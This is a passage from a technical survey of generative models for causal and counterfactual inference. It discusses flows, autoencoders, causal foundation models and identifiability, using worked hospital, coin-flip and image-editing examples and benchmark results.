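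$$\hat y = \Phi^{-1}\big(\Phi(y;\, x, a);\; x,\, 1 - a\big).$$

When the outcome is a single number, the paths of such a flow can't cross, so a higher outcome always gets a higher noise value. A well-trained PO-Flow therefore keeps every unit's rank, which follows from the flow's structure rather than from the data. For the untreated unit with outcome $-0.3$, it returns a counterfactual of 0.7, which is correct if the true mechanism is $U - 1$ and wrong if it is $-U$.

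The 2026 version states the conditions for recovering an individual's counterfactual separately from the training method. The noise in the true mechanism must be independent of treatment given the covariates. The encoded outcomes must also have the same distribution under both treatments, which perfect training would ensure. The last condition applies to the map from a unit's true noise to its code, which is the true mechanism followed by the learned encoder. If the outcome is a single number, this map must increase with the noise under both treatments. If the outcome is several numbers, the map must be triangular in a common order or the gradient of a convex function. Nobody can check this condition directly, because it involves the unknown mechanism, and PO-Flow's training doesn't enforce it.

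With several outcomes, the encoder for treated patients can rotate the noise, as in the earlier blood-pressure example, and still fit every distribution. Wu and colleagues show that this can happen even with a drug that affects nobody. The estimated effects are then large for most patients but average to zero.

The weighting instead addresses the shortage of data where one treatment is rare. PO-Flow estimates each unit's propensity with a model fitted to other units and weights the unit's loss by the inverse propensity. It then caps the largest weights and shrinks all of them towards 1. Wu and colleagues compared versions with and without weights on four benchmarks with simulated outcomes. The table gives root-mean-square errors. The regression networks in the fourth column take only covariates and treatment as input.

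| Benchmark | Unit's counterfactual, no weights | Unit's counterfactual, weights | Unit's counterfactual, best regression network | Average effect given covariates, no weights | Average effect given covariates, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIC 2016 | 1.53 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| ACIC 2018 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| IHDP | 1.69 | 1.57 | 1.50 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| IBM | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

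On ACIC 2016, weighting halved the error in the average effect but barely changed the error for individual units. On IBM, weighting could do little to compensate for poor overlap between the treated and untreated groups. The method clipped about 37% of the estimated propensities because they were so extreme, and the groups still differed greatly after weighting.

These benchmarks can't test the pairing because it is built into their data. They add the same noise to a unit's outcome under both treatments, as in the tutoring example, so the true counterfactual always keeps the unit's rank. PO-Flow's very low errors on ACIC 2018 and IBM show how much using a unit's observed outcome can help when the pairing is right. On ACIC 2016 and IHDP, a regression network that ignored that outcome did better than PO-Flow, even though the shared noise should have given PO-Flow an advantage.

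Using the observed outcome helps most clearly with images. The benchmark consists of handwritten digits at low and high brightness, and the covariates include the digit's identity and stroke thickness but not the rest of the handwriting. With pixel values between −1 and 1, PO-Flow's error on the individual counterfactual image was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for a version of GANITE adapted for the PO-Flow paper and 0.30 for the best regression network. Given only the covariates, PO-Flow did slightly worse than the regression networks (0.35 against 0.31). Two regression networks also had lower error than PO-Flow on the unit's counterfactual in a version of ACIC 2016 with ten outcomes per unit (0.45 against 0.50).

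### Using the shape of the noise

One way to settle the pairing is to find a feature of the data that a wrong pairing would change. Foster, Vezér and colleagues (2022) identify the shape of the noise distribution as such a feature in *Contrastive Mixture of Posteriors for Counterfactual Inference, Data Integration and Fairness*. Their method, CoMP, trains a conditional variational autoencoder with a penalty that moves each cell's code towards regions where codes from the other condition are dense. Once the codes from treated and untreated cells overlap completely, the model encodes a cell under one condition and decodes it under the other.

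Overlap alone doesn't determine the pairing, because a normal distribution looks the same after a rotation. But a lopsided distribution looks different after one. In the coin-flip example, suppose most units have $U$ near 0 and few have $U$ near 1. Most untreated outcomes then lie near $-1$ if they equal $U - 1$, and near 0 if they equal $-U$. We can therefore tell the two models apart from the data, which was impossible when $U$ was spread evenly.

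The theorem extends this idea to many dimensions. It assumes that the hidden features are linear mixtures of independent, non-normal components, and that the decoder for each condition is linear. A classical result from independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals, then recovers the components under each condition, except for their order and sign. Because the order or signs could still differ between the two conditions, the theorem also requires that no reordering or sign change leaves the distribution of the components unchanged. Each component must therefore have an asymmetric distribution, and no two components may have identical or mirror-image distributions. Under these assumptions, unpaired data determine every cell's counterfactual.

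The theorem's linear decoder is a strong assumption. A curved function can map a cluster of units at one end of the scale to a cluster at the other, so a flexible decoder can reverse the ranks and still match the skewed data. CoMP's own decoders are small nonlinear networks, which the theorem does not cover. Foster and colleagues found that the predicted counterfactuals were stable when they retrained with different random seeds, which is reassuring, but networks of the same design may also converge to the same wrong answer.

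CoMP was tested on human immune cells, some of which had received interferon, a signalling protein that cells release during infections. The model encoded untreated cells and decoded them as treated, and the results were compared with real treated cells of the same type. CoMP predicted the changes in the 50 most affected genes more accurately than earlier methods, which tended to understate them. The model never saw cell-type labels, so this result is evidence that it pairs untreated cells with treated cells of the same type, but not that it pairs the right individual cells within a type.

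Forcing the codes to overlap also assumes that the two groups of cells have the same mix of cell types. If monocytes, a kind of white blood cell, were 10% of the untreated cells and 30% of the treated ones, full overlap would place 20% of the untreated cells, all of other types, among the treated monocytes, and decoding would turn them into monocytes. Foster and colleagues acknowledge this risk of over-correction and suggest a weaker penalty in such cases.

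### Editing named properties of a cell

Biologists may want to change a cell's type or the activity of one of its signalling pathways, as well as the drug it received. *Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing* (Andersson, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) introduces scCBGM, which splits a cell's code into named concepts, such as cell type or drug dose, and a remainder for everything else. To edit a cell, scCBGM encodes it, changes the chosen concepts, keeps the remainder and decodes the result. A penalty on the covariance between the two parts discourages the remainder from carrying information about the concepts.

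They also trained flow-matching models that take this code as input. These models can generate the edited cell from fresh random noise, or run the original cell back to its own noise and start from there. On the same kind of interferon data, the researchers gave the models seven broad cell types but hid 14 finer subtypes, then checked whether edited cells of each subtype matched real treated cells of that subtype. The score is a distance, scaled so that a value below 1 means the edited cells are a closer match than the closest group of real cells in the training data.

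For B cells, an ordinary flow without scCBGM's code scored 0.93 when it started from fresh noise and 0.49 when it started from the cell's own noise (lower is better). The cell's measurements therefore carry information about its hidden subtype. With scCBGM's code, the score fell to 0.09. Across three datasets, the scCBGM flows matched or beat the ordinary ones in 12 of 14 cell groups. One exception was a group of monocytes, for which the ordinary flow scored 0.39 and the scCBGM flow scored 1.17, worse than the closest real group.

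These scores compare populations, and Andersson and colleagues warn that accuracy at that level does not guarantee correct edits of individual cells. So they also simulated cells, changing each cell's concepts while holding its noise fixed, which gave them the true counterfactuals. The flow version of scCBGM had the lowest errors on all three simulated datasets, a result that applies to cells that respond as the simulator does.

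They also try to prove that the training objective leads to the right counterfactuals given enough data. The proof shows that the decoder agrees with the true mechanism for the concepts each cell actually has, but then assumes without justification that they also agree when other concepts are substituted. In the coin-flip example, if a model has learned $-U$ and the true mechanism is $U - 1$, the model reconstructs every unit, predicts its treatment correctly and has a remainder unrelated to treatment, but its counterfactuals are wrong.

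The edits can still suggest experiments. In data from mouse livers, stellate cells responded only weakly to low doses of the toxin TCDD. Andersson and colleagues compared treated and untreated stellate cells to find which signalling pathways differed, then raised the activity of those pathways in the model while simulating a dose. The edited cells resembled those that had responded to high doses. A laboratory could test this prediction on a group of cells by activating the same pathways before giving the toxin, but it could not test it on any cell it had already measured.

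## How much of the causal graph has to be specified?

Deep SCMs need the full causal graph, cell-editing methods need none of it, and other methods need some of the causal structure. A recent group of methods doesn't require a researcher to specify any causal structure when applying them, because their networks have already trained on thousands or millions of simulated causal models.

| What the researcher supplies | Questions it can answer | What goes wrong if it is false |
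|---|---|---|
| The full causal graph | Effects of intervening on any variable, and individual counterfactuals if the mechanisms also have a restricted form | A missing arrow cuts off a real effect |
| A causal order | The same questions, given enough data | A variable placed before its cause does not respond when the cause changes |
| The split into covariates, treatment and outcome | How one outcome responds to one treatment | Missing confounders, or covariates that the treatment changes, bias the answer |
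| A prior over many possible models | Whatever the simulated training covered, as a weighted range of answers | The true answer gets too little weight, or none |

A researcher can also supply more than the graph. *CasualSynth* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) starts from a complete SCM, including its equations. It draws values from the equations, and a language model turns each set into text such as a clinical note. It stores the noise behind every record, so a counterfactual needs no abduction, but it is only as good as the equations.

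### Six models for one dataset

Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, give an example that shows what even a little structure is worth. A treatment $T$, a measurement $X$ and an outcome $Y$ are jointly normal, each with a standard deviation of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. If treatment comes first and the outcome last, these equations produce the data:

$$T := U_T, \qquad X := \tfrac{1}{2}T + U_X, \qquad Y := \tfrac{1}{3}T + \tfrac{1}{3}X + U_Y.$$

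The same equations with the variables' roles exchanged produce exactly the same distribution, so all six orders of the three variables fit.

Suppose one person's treatment had been 2 units higher. In the model above, $X$ rises by 1 and the outcome $Y$ rises by $\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$. The outcome also rises by 1 if the order is $T, Y, X$. If $X$ comes before treatment and the outcome after it, $X$ does not change and the outcome rises by only 0.67. In the three orders that put the outcome before the treatment, the outcome doesn't change. Specifying a causal order determines which of these answers applies, which collecting more data cannot do.

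### When an order is enough

In *Causal normalizing flows*, Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera (2023) prove that a causal order, which lists causes before their effects, is enough for a large class of SCMs. They assume that the mechanisms are smooth and invertible, the graph has no loops and the noise terms are independent. Their model is a single flow that turns all the variables into noise, and the noise for each variable depends only on that variable and those before it in the order.

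The order works because the variables before a given one include all its direct causes and none of its effects, so a model can condition on all of them. In a perfect fit, any that are not direct causes have zero influence, so the absent arrows can be learned from the data. The flow also makes each variable increase with its own noise, which fixes the pairing, as in Chen and Du's theorem.

The assumption that mechanisms are increasing is restrictive when the treatment is binary. Javaloy and colleagues show that any SCM in their class can be rewritten in this form with the same observed distribution, but the counterfactuals may change. Like PO-Flow, a causal normalising flow would therefore get the coin-flip example wrong if the true mechanism were $-U$.

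A causal order gives less information than a graph because it doesn't specify which arrows are absent, so the model has to learn this in training. In one chain from the paper, $x_1 := u_1$, $x_2 := 2x_1 + u_2$ and $x_3 := 3x_2 + u_3$, the order allows an arrow from $x_1$ to $x_3$, but the graph excludes it. If $u_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.1 and $u_3$ has a standard deviation of 1, then $x_2$ is almost exactly $2x_1$, and the false equation $x_3 := 2x_1 + 2x_2 + u_3$ fits nearly as well as the true one.

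A unit with $(x_1, x_2, x_3) = (1, 2, 7)$ has $u_3 = 1$ under both equations. If we set its $x_2$ to 0, the true equation gives $x_3 = 1$ and the false one gives 3. With 100 observations, the standard error of the coefficient on $x_2$ is about 1, as large as the difference between the two equations' coefficients. Specifying the graph rules out the false equation without relying on this estimate.

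The graph is easiest to build into a flow that maps data to noise. In that direction, each noise value depends only on its variable and that variable's direct causes, as in $u_3 = x_3 - 3x_2$, so a one-layer network can encode the graph by omitting all other connections. In the opposite direction, each variable depends on its own noise and that of every ancestor, as in $x_3 = 6u_1 + 3u_2 + u_3$, so direct and indirect effects look alike. The one-layer network from data to noise did best in Javaloy and colleagues' tests.

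One test compared a flow given the causal graph with the earlier flow from *Causal Autoregressive Flows* (2020), which uses only the causal order of the variables. The test had nine variables in two chains that share their first and last members. The order allows 36 arrows, but only nine exist. Both flows fitted the data equally well, but the average counterfactual error was 0.01 with the graph and 0.08 with only the order. Some of the gap may come from other differences between the networks, since the best order-only flows generally had more layers.

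Researchers often know only some of the arrows in a causal graph. In that case, Javaloy and colleagues treat variables with unknown relations as one block and apply the theory between blocks. For a German credit dataset, they sorted seven features into four blocks. This lets them ask how changing a person's recorded sex would alter the features in each block, but it does not show how features within a block affect one another.

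### Should an older face have grey hair?

Image editors usually change one feature and try to keep the rest. In *Counterfactual Image Editing*, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) study how the change should affect other features. In their example, most of the old people in a collection of portraits are men and most of the young people are women. An editor that follows this correlation may turn a woman into a man when asked to make her older, while one that keeps every other feature fixed will never give her grey hair.

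An augmented SCM models the images. Within it, an ordinary SCM produces a few labelled features, here gender, age and grey hair, and one further mechanism turns these features and some noise into pixels. The labelled features must be visible in the image.

In the example, 40% of the old people and 20% of the young people have grey hair. In one model, age affects hair colour, and a young man without grey hair would have a 40% chance of it if he were old. In another, hair colour depends on the hidden factor behind age and not on age itself, so editing his age would never turn his hair grey. Both models produce the same images with the same labels.

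The graph's arrow from age to hair rules out the second model, but the graph doesn't determine a single answer. Of 100 young people, 80 have no grey hair. If all 100 were old, 40 would have it. At least 20 of those 40 must come from the 80, and all 40 could, so the chance that our young man would have grey hair if he were old is between 25% and 50%. If we also assume that ageing never removes grey hair, it is exactly 25%. Pan and Bareinboim's "true" model, which gives 40%, violates that assumption, because 60% of its grey-haired young people would lose their grey hair by becoming old.

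Unlabelled features cause a worse problem. Suppose half the people in every group smile. In one model, smiling has nothing to do with age, while in another, changing a person's age always switches the smile on or off. Both models again produce the same distribution of images, and the graph allows both because it lets age affect the image in any way. Pan and Bareinboim apply the causal hierarchy theorem to images and prove that the joint distribution of an image and its counterfactual version is not identifiable even from labelled images and the graph.

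They replace it with a weaker guarantee. The user names the labelled features that matter, and the model must keep the counterfactual probabilities of those features within the tightest bounds that the data and graph allow. For example, if the user names gender, age and hair, a man who is made older must stay a man, and his hair must turn grey with a probability between 25% and 50%, but his smile can change in any way. Any augmented SCM that respects the graph and perfectly fits the images and labels meets this standard.

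Pan and Bareinboim tested their model on coloured digits, some with a blue bar across the top. In one test, the digit affected whether the bar appeared, and digit and colour were correlated without either affecting the other. Changing a red 3 with a bar into a 6 should therefore keep it red and remove the bar at least 66% of the time. A conditional variational autoencoder often changed the colour and hardly ever removed the bar. A method that treats the features as independent kept both the colour and the bar. Only Pan and Bareinboim's model stayed within the bounds. The method with independent features was also correct when the task was to remove the bar, so keeping the other features fixed is a sound rule when the edited feature affects no other labelled feature.

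A wrong graph can do harm during training. *FlexCausal* (Jin, Tao and Zhai, 2026) fixes the graph in advance and uses it to sort features into the edited one, those downstream of it and those that must not change. It then decodes each edited image, encodes it again and penalises any change in the features that should have stayed the same. If the graph omitted the arrow from age to hair, this penalty would train the model to keep a man's dark hair dark when making him older.

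### Feeding a learned graph to a generator

Causal discovery algorithms infer a graph from data, often by testing which variables are independent once others are held fixed. If $A$ affects $C$ only through $B$, then $A$ and $C$ are independent among cases with the same $B$. The same holds if the chain runs backwards or if $B$ causes both, so these tests cannot tell the three graphs apart. The algorithms therefore return a Markov equivalence class, the set of all graphs that imply the same independences. In the example with six models, no two variables are ever independent, so an algorithm would find that all three are connected but could not determine the direction of any connection. The effect of treatment differs across the graphs in this class.

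Assumptions about the mechanisms can shrink the class of graphs consistent with the data. For example, when an effect is a nonlinear function of its causes plus noise, a model in the true direction usually fits better than one in the reverse direction. *CDFM* (2026) proves that without some restriction of this kind, nobody can learn the direction of an arrow from observational data.

A finite sample may not reveal the graph, even where the data determine it in principle. Han and colleagues compared methods on seven simulated datasets where the data do determine the graph in principle, with 2,000 observations each. They estimated a partial graph with PC, a standard algorithm based on independence tests, and passed it to a causal normalising flow. On five of the seven datasets, the flow's counterfactuals were further from the truth than a prediction that the intervention leaves the recorded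 outcome unchanged.

They also used a physics-based simulator of a production line and asked whether a part would have passed inspection under a different pressing force. At the stronger of two forces, repeating the recorded result was right for only 12% of parts. FiP, a method that infers a causal order with a pretrained network, put the inspection before the pressing force, so it left every result unchanged and also scored 12%.

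Variational causal inference, the cell-editing method from the previous section, splits the variables into covariates, treatment and outcome, and it also scored 12%. It assumes that treatment does not affect the covariates, but many measurements on a production line come after the pressing and change with it.

### Training on simulated causal models

Causal foundation models skip the separate step of choosing a graph. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes them as pretrained networks that estimate causal quantities on new datasets without further training. The network takes a whole dataset as input, much as a language model takes a prompt, along with a question about an intervention.

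Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, train such a network in four steps:

1. Draw a random SCM, with its graph, equations and noise.
2. Generate an observational dataset from it.
3. Set the treatment in the same SCM and record the resulting outcomes.
4. Show the network only the observational dataset, a new unit's pre-treatment covariates and the treatment, and adjust the network to give the recorded outcome a higher probability.

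After training on millions of SCMs, the network can be applied to real data without a specified graph. In simulated tests, it did about as well as methods given the true graph and better than standard methods without it. When a hidden confounder made the effect impossible to determine, it predicted a suitably wide range of outcomes.

Robertson and colleagues prove that training brings the network as close as possible to the true interventional distribution, on average over the simulated SCMs. They stress that this does not make every causal effect estimable, and that performance on real data depends on how well the simulator matches reality. Their calibration result also depends on that match, since the test data came from simulators much like the one used for training.

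Some causal foundation models train only on SCMs in which the data determine the effect, such as those that satisfy strong ignorability. Their estimates are accurate when that condition holds but misleading otherwise. Do-PFN and the model in *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* (2025) train on SCMs with many different structures and average over the graphs that fit the data. If the true model is $Y := 0.25\,T$ plus normal noise, an arrow in either direction fits the data equally well, and these models return an equal mixture of the answers under the two graphs.

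Reuter, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *Use What You Know*, let the user tell the network what is known about the direction of causation. For each ordered pair of variables, the user enters 1 if the first is known to cause the second, −1 if it is known not to, and 0 if this is unknown. Indirect causes count, so the user can enter that smoking causes cancer without deciding whether it does so directly, which depends on which biological steps the dataset records. Many entries of −1 follow from timing, because a later measurement cannot cause an earlier one. In the example above, entering that the outcome does not cause treatment would remove three of the six models.

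On three of four benchmarks with simulated outcomes, entries that encode ignorability reduced the relative error in the average effect, in one case from 0.46 to 0.17. They did not help on the fourth, where treated and untreated groups differed greatly in size. Wrong entries quickly made the predictions worse, while replacing correct entries with 0 (unknown) worsened them only gradually, so a doubtful arrow is better left unknown. Reuter and colleagues assume throughout that there are no hidden variables.

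These models predict what would happen under an intervention, without using a unit's observed outcome. *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (2026) trains on counterfactuals with the noise held fixed and also predicts the graph. According to Han and colleagues, however, its user must supply the counterfactual values of all the other variables, which are usually unknown when treatment affects them. Their model, CAFE, takes only the dataset, one individual's recorded values and the new treatment.

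CAFE's simulator draws between 3 and 64 variables in a random order and connects some of them with arrows. Each mechanism is a small random network plus a noise term, which is normal half the time and otherwise follows one of four other distributions or is absent. There are no hidden variables, and the noise terms are independent. Because the noise is additive, under mild conditions each graph that fits the data gives one counterfactual per individual, so with unlimited data only the graph remains uncertain.

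In the six-model example, the ideal answer for a treatment 2 units higher is a 1/2 chance that the outcome stays the same, a 1/3 chance that it rises by 1, and a 1/6 chance that it rises by 0.67. CAFE came close to such mixtures with 1,000 observations. It had the lowest error on six of the seven simulated datasets. In the production-line test, it was right about at least 98% of the parts, even though the simulator has 104 hidden variables and non-additive noise.

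### Assumptions inside the simulator

The weights in that mixture come from Han and colleagues' simulator, which draws the six orders equally often. The data fit all six equally well, so each keeps a weight of one sixth. The average prediction is a rise of 0.44, which is wrong in all six models. A simulator that never placed an outcome before its treatment would lead to a predicted rise of 0.89 from the same data.

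A simulator can give some answers no weight. In the coin-flip example, a simulator restricted to additive noise can produce the mechanism $U - 1$ for untreated units but never $-U$. A network trained on it would treat an answer of 0.3 as impossible for the unit with an outcome of $-0.3$, however many observations it received. Stith and colleagues define identifiability relative to a set of allowed models, and choosing a simulator is one way to choose that set. *CDFM* takes the same view of learning graphs, and describes a foundation model as covering a broad range of assumptions rather than removing them.

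Training on simulations therefore moves the assumptions into the simulator. A researcher who is unsure about the graph can include several, and the output shows how much the results differ between them. The simulator can also make linear mechanisms more likely without requiring every mechanism to be linear.

Causal assumptions are harder to see in a simulator than in a causal graph. A doctor can look at a graph and dispute it, but a simulator is a long list of sampling choices whose combined effect may surprise even the people who made them. Reuter and colleagues found that in their more complex simulator, predicted outcomes differed little between intervening to give a treatment and merely observing it. Training on that simulator builds an assumption of little confounding into the network, although nobody intended it.

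CAFE's success on the production line is encouraging, but that test was a simulation, and one good result outside the training assumptions does not show which violations of them are harmless. Researchers could learn more by training a second network on a different but equally plausible simulator and comparing the two networks' estimates on the same real dataset. Do-PFN took 48 hours to train on a single ordinary graphics card, so this comparison is practical.

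## What can be generated when some confounders are unmeasured?

Most of the methods so far need records of everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Hospital records rarely go that far, because doctors also act on things they never write down. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example had not recorded severity. Its records would show only that half of the patients got the drug and that 58% of those recovered. The recovery rate if everyone got the drug is an average over the two halves:

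$$P(Y(1)=1) = \underbrace{0.5 \times 58\%}_{\text{treated}} + \underbrace{0.5 \times q}_{\text{untreated}},$$

where $q$ is the share of untreated patients who would have recovered on the drug. Under ignorability, treated patients of the same severity show what $q$ is. Without it, $q$ could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the recovery rate could be anything from 29% to 79%. In the original example $q$ is 82%, which gives the correct answer of 70%. In the variant where doctors favoured robust-looking patients, $q$ is 66%, which gives 62%.

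The range is as wide as the untreated share of patients, so records from more patients would not narrow it. Recording severity would not narrow it either, unless the researcher also assumed ignorability. The same reasoning applies within each severity group, and the groups' ranges average to 29–79%. The range for the drug's average effect is always 100 percentage points wide. It always includes zero, because the records could have been the same even if the drug did nothing for anyone.

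If half the patients in the records were treated, a generator of outcomes under universal treatment should draw half its samples from the treated patients' outcome distribution. The records don't constrain the other half, which represents the untreated patients. If the outcome has no maximum, as with the cost of a hospital stay, the records put no upper limit on the average either.

A researcher needs only a suitable list of covariates if ignorability holds, but otherwise has to state which variables the unmeasured confounder does and does not affect. The answer can depend on a single arrow in the causal graph.

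### Sampling through a graph with hidden confounders

Suppose the hospital also records whether each patient's infection cleared within a week. The drug helps only by clearing the infection. Severity affects who gets the drug and who recovers, but not whether the infection clears. With these invented numbers, the infection clears in 75% of treated patients and 25% of untreated ones, and the recovery rates are:

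| | Infection cleared | Infection not cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 68% | 28% |
| Untreated | 92% | 52% |
| Average of the two halves | 80% | 40% |

Untreated patients do better in each column because they are less ill, so treatment status partly stands in for the missing severity. Averaging over the two halves gives the recovery rate if the infection cleared in everyone (80%) or in no one (40%). The drug clears it in 75% of patients, so the recovery rate under universal treatment is $0.75 \times 80\% + 0.25 \times 40\% = 70\%$, without any record of severity. This is the front-door formula:

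$$P(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_m P(m \mid a) \sum_{a'} P(a')\,P(y \mid m, a').$$

If severe illness also made infections harder to clear, the formula would no longer be valid.

The sums are easy for yes-or-no variables but infeasible when $a$ is an image. Rahman, Jordan and Kocaoglu (2024), in *Conditional Generative Models are Sufficient to Sample from Any Causal Effect Estimand*, replace them with sampling. One of their examples is writing a report from a chest X-ray. The X-ray determines the diagnosis and the diagnosis determines the report, but the hospital, which nobody recorded, affects both the look of the X-ray and the style of the report. Their method, ID-GEN, trains three conditional generators:

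1. One draws a diagnosis given an X-ray.
2. One draws an unrelated X-ray from the overall distribution.
3. One draws a report given a diagnosis and an X-ray.

To generate a report, the first model produces a diagnosis from the real X-ray, and the third model receives that diagnosis along with an unrelated X-ray. The unrelated X-ray carries the marks of a random hospital, so across many samples the reports average over hospital styles. The report model isn't a structural equation, because it takes an X-ray as input although the graph has no arrow from the X-ray to the report.

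For other graphs, ID-GEN follows an algorithm by Ilya Shpitser and Pearl that either finds a formula for an interventional distribution or shows that none exists. ID-GEN sorts the variables into groups linked by hidden confounders and trains models for each group. Two groups may each need the other's output, so neither can be sampled completely before the other. ID-GEN therefore trains every model for all possible inputs, connects the models into one network, and then samples the variables in causal order. For some graphs, it must first generate a dataset that simulates an intervention on one variable and train later models on that dataset.

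Rahman and colleagues prove that this procedure can sample from every interventional distribution that the graph makes identifiable. They assume that the graph is correct, including where it places the hidden confounders, that every combination of values has positive probability, and that each model learns its distribution perfectly. For the hospital without the infection records, the algorithm returns a failure.

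One test of ID-GEN used images of coloured digits. In the graph, an image $W_1$ affects a short code, the code affects an image $X$, and $X$ affects an image $Y$. A hidden factor gives $W_1$ and $Y$ the same colour, and another gives $W_1$ and $X$ the same stroke thickness. In the data, a red $X$ usually comes with a red, green or blue $Y$. But $X$ affects only which digit $Y$ shows, so setting $X$ to red should produce one of those three colours half the time. They appeared 77% of the time with an ordinary conditional diffusion model, 79% with a diffusion model that follows the graph but assumes no hidden confounders, and 58% with ID-GEN. Part of ID-GEN's remaining error came from an uneven split among the three colours, with green at 24% and red at 13%.

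A rival method trained two networks together, feeding both the same noise to represent the hidden confounder, and produced digits with blended colours. Such joint training is difficult with images because the discriminator has to evaluate them in pairs. According to Rahman and colleagues, an earlier modular method by Rahman and Kocaoglu reduces the need for joint training in some graphs but may have difficulty converging as the number of images grows. ID-GEN trains each model separately, so researchers can also use pretrained generators.

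ID-GEN needs the full graph, may need new training for a substantially different question, and gives interventional distributions, not unit-level counterfactuals. *DeCaFlow* (Almodóvar, Javaloy and colleagues, 2025) avoids the retraining by fitting one flow per dataset, which can then answer every interventional question that the graph makes identifiable. It outperformed earlier approaches on a gene-network benchmark with three hidden confounders and hundreds of causal questions. The paper also proves that a counterfactual question is identifiable whenever its interventional counterpart is. The coin-flip models show that this holds only for restricted mechanisms, such as those of the causal normalising flows that DeCaFlow builds on. *Spatial Deconfounder* (2025) notes that such models also handle only certain kinds of variable, such as continuous treatments.

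### Fitting the data twice

Neural causal models, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2021, represent hidden confounding directly. Each variable has its own network, and the networks for each set of variables that share a hidden confounder receive the same random number between 0 and 1. In the hospital without infection records, the treatment and recovery networks would both receive one such number.

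The procedure described earlier, which seeks the smallest and largest answers that fit the data, then tests whether the answer is unique. The training loss for the largest answer is

$$-\log P(\text{data}) - \lambda \log P(y \mid do(x)),$$

where $\lambda$ starts at 1 and falls to 0.001, so that the fit to the data dominates by the end. In the hospital, one network could learn that every untreated patient would have failed to recover on the drug, and the other that every one would have recovered. Both fit the records, and with perfect training their answers would be 29% and 79%. Adding the infection records and their arrows would bring both answers to 70%.

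Xia and colleagues tried the test on eight graphs with yes-or-no variables. In the four where the effect was identifiable, the gap between the two answers gradually shrank towards zero. In the other four it quickly grew and stayed large. In practice the gap never reaches exactly zero, so the researcher has to choose a threshold.

Xia, Pan and Bareinboim (2022), in *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation*, extend the test to counterfactual questions and to combinations of observational and experimental data. Their casino example shows why the graph still matters when experiments are available. Each day the casino gives one of three machines a 60% chance of winning, one 40% and one 20%. It guesses from a customer's mood which machine she will choose, and always gives that machine the 40% chance. Customers then win 40% of the time on the machines they choose, and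 would also win 40% of the time on any machine an experimenter assigned them. The observational and experimental data agree, so they show no sign of confounding. Yet a customer who chose machine 2 would have won 60% of the time on machine 0. A graph without a hidden confounder rules this out, because it implies that a customer's choice is unrelated to how she would have done on the other machines.

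The 32 tests combined four questions, four graphs, and data with or without an experiment. They compared a version trained against a discriminator with one trained by maximum likelihood. The likelihood version was slightly better at recognising identifiable questions but much worse at recognising unidentifiable ones. Failing to recognise an unidentifiable question is the more dangerous mistake because it produces a misleading answer that appears reliable. For identifiable questions, the discriminator version's error fell below 0.05 given enough data, even when the covariate consisted of 16 yes-or-no values, though that is still tiny compared with an image.

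### Instruments

An instrument, like the random offer of job training mentioned earlier, can also narrow the range. Suppose the hospital sends reminders to the doctors of randomly chosen patients, and 90% of those patients then get the drug. Of all patients whose doctors get reminders, 61% get the drug and recover. The other 10% are untreated, so the recovery rate under universal treatment must be between 61% and 71%. This range is much narrower than 29–79% and requires no model of severity, but it assumes that a reminder affects recovery only through the drug. If reminded doctors also check on their patients more often, the range may exclude the true rate.

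An instrument alone usually doesn't give a single answer, and the instrument graph was among the four non-identifiable ones in the 2021 tests. To get a single answer, we have to restrict the mechanism, for example to the monotone, invertible mechanisms discussed earlier. *Flow IV* (2025) trains a flow for this setting that maps noise to the instrument, the treatment and the outcome, following the graph. Earlier flows of this kind gave every variable independent noise. Flow IV adds a second flow that learns how the treatment noise and the outcome noise depend on each other. In the hospital example, hidden severity would create this dependence. Flow IV then generates counterfactuals by abduction, action and prediction.

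### Proxies and the causal effect variational autoencoder

A proxy is a noisy measurement of a hidden confounder. Suppose a nurse notes whether each patient looks severely ill, and is right 80% of the time regardless of treatment or outcome. Using the note in place of severity in the adjustment formula gives 61%, which is closer to the correct 70% than the unadjusted 58%.

If we know the nurse's error rate, we can calculate the correct answer. She marks 340 of the 500 treated patients as severe. If $n$ of them really are severe, then $0.8n + 0.2(500 - n) = 340$, so $n = 400$. Of the 290 treated patients who recovered, she marks 178 as severe, and the same calculation shows that 200 really were. The recovery rates are therefore 50% for treated severe patients and 90% for treated mild ones, as in the original table, and adjusting for true severity gives 70%.

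The correction depends on the graph. If doctors had chosen treatments by reading the note, and nothing else affected both treatment and recovery, the records would be identical but 61% would be the right answer.

The error rate is usually unknown. Louizos, Shalit and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models*, tried to learn the hidden confounder from many proxies, such as income and place of residence for socio-economic status. Their causal effect variational autoencoder (CEVAE) represents each person by a latent code. Decoder networks predict the proxies and the treatment from the code, and the outcome from the code and the treatment. After training, CEVAE averages the predicted outcomes over the codes, just as the adjustment formula averages over recorded covariates. Its "individual" effects are averages for people with the same proxies, not unit-level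 counterfactuals. In experiments that added increasing noise to known confounders, CEVAE was more robust than existing methods.

Their theorem states that CEVAE gives the correct effect if it recovers the joint distribution of the confounder, proxies, treatment and outcome. They acknowledged that there is little theory on when a variational autoencoder can do that. *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* (2021) objects that the theorem assumes the difficult step, because once that distribution is known, the ordinary adjustment formula gives the effect. Earlier proofs that the effect can be identified from proxies required two proxies with a specific structure and further conditions on the distributions.

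*A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation* (Rissanen and Marttinen, 2021) tested CEVAE on problems where exact methods exist. When all the variables were normal and the relationships linear, CEVAE's estimates approached the truth as the data grew. When all the variables were binary, its estimates did not approach the truth, although those from an exact formula did. CEVAE's latent code follows a normal distribution, while the true confounder had only two values. A version with a binary code could get the right answer but sometimes got stuck during training.

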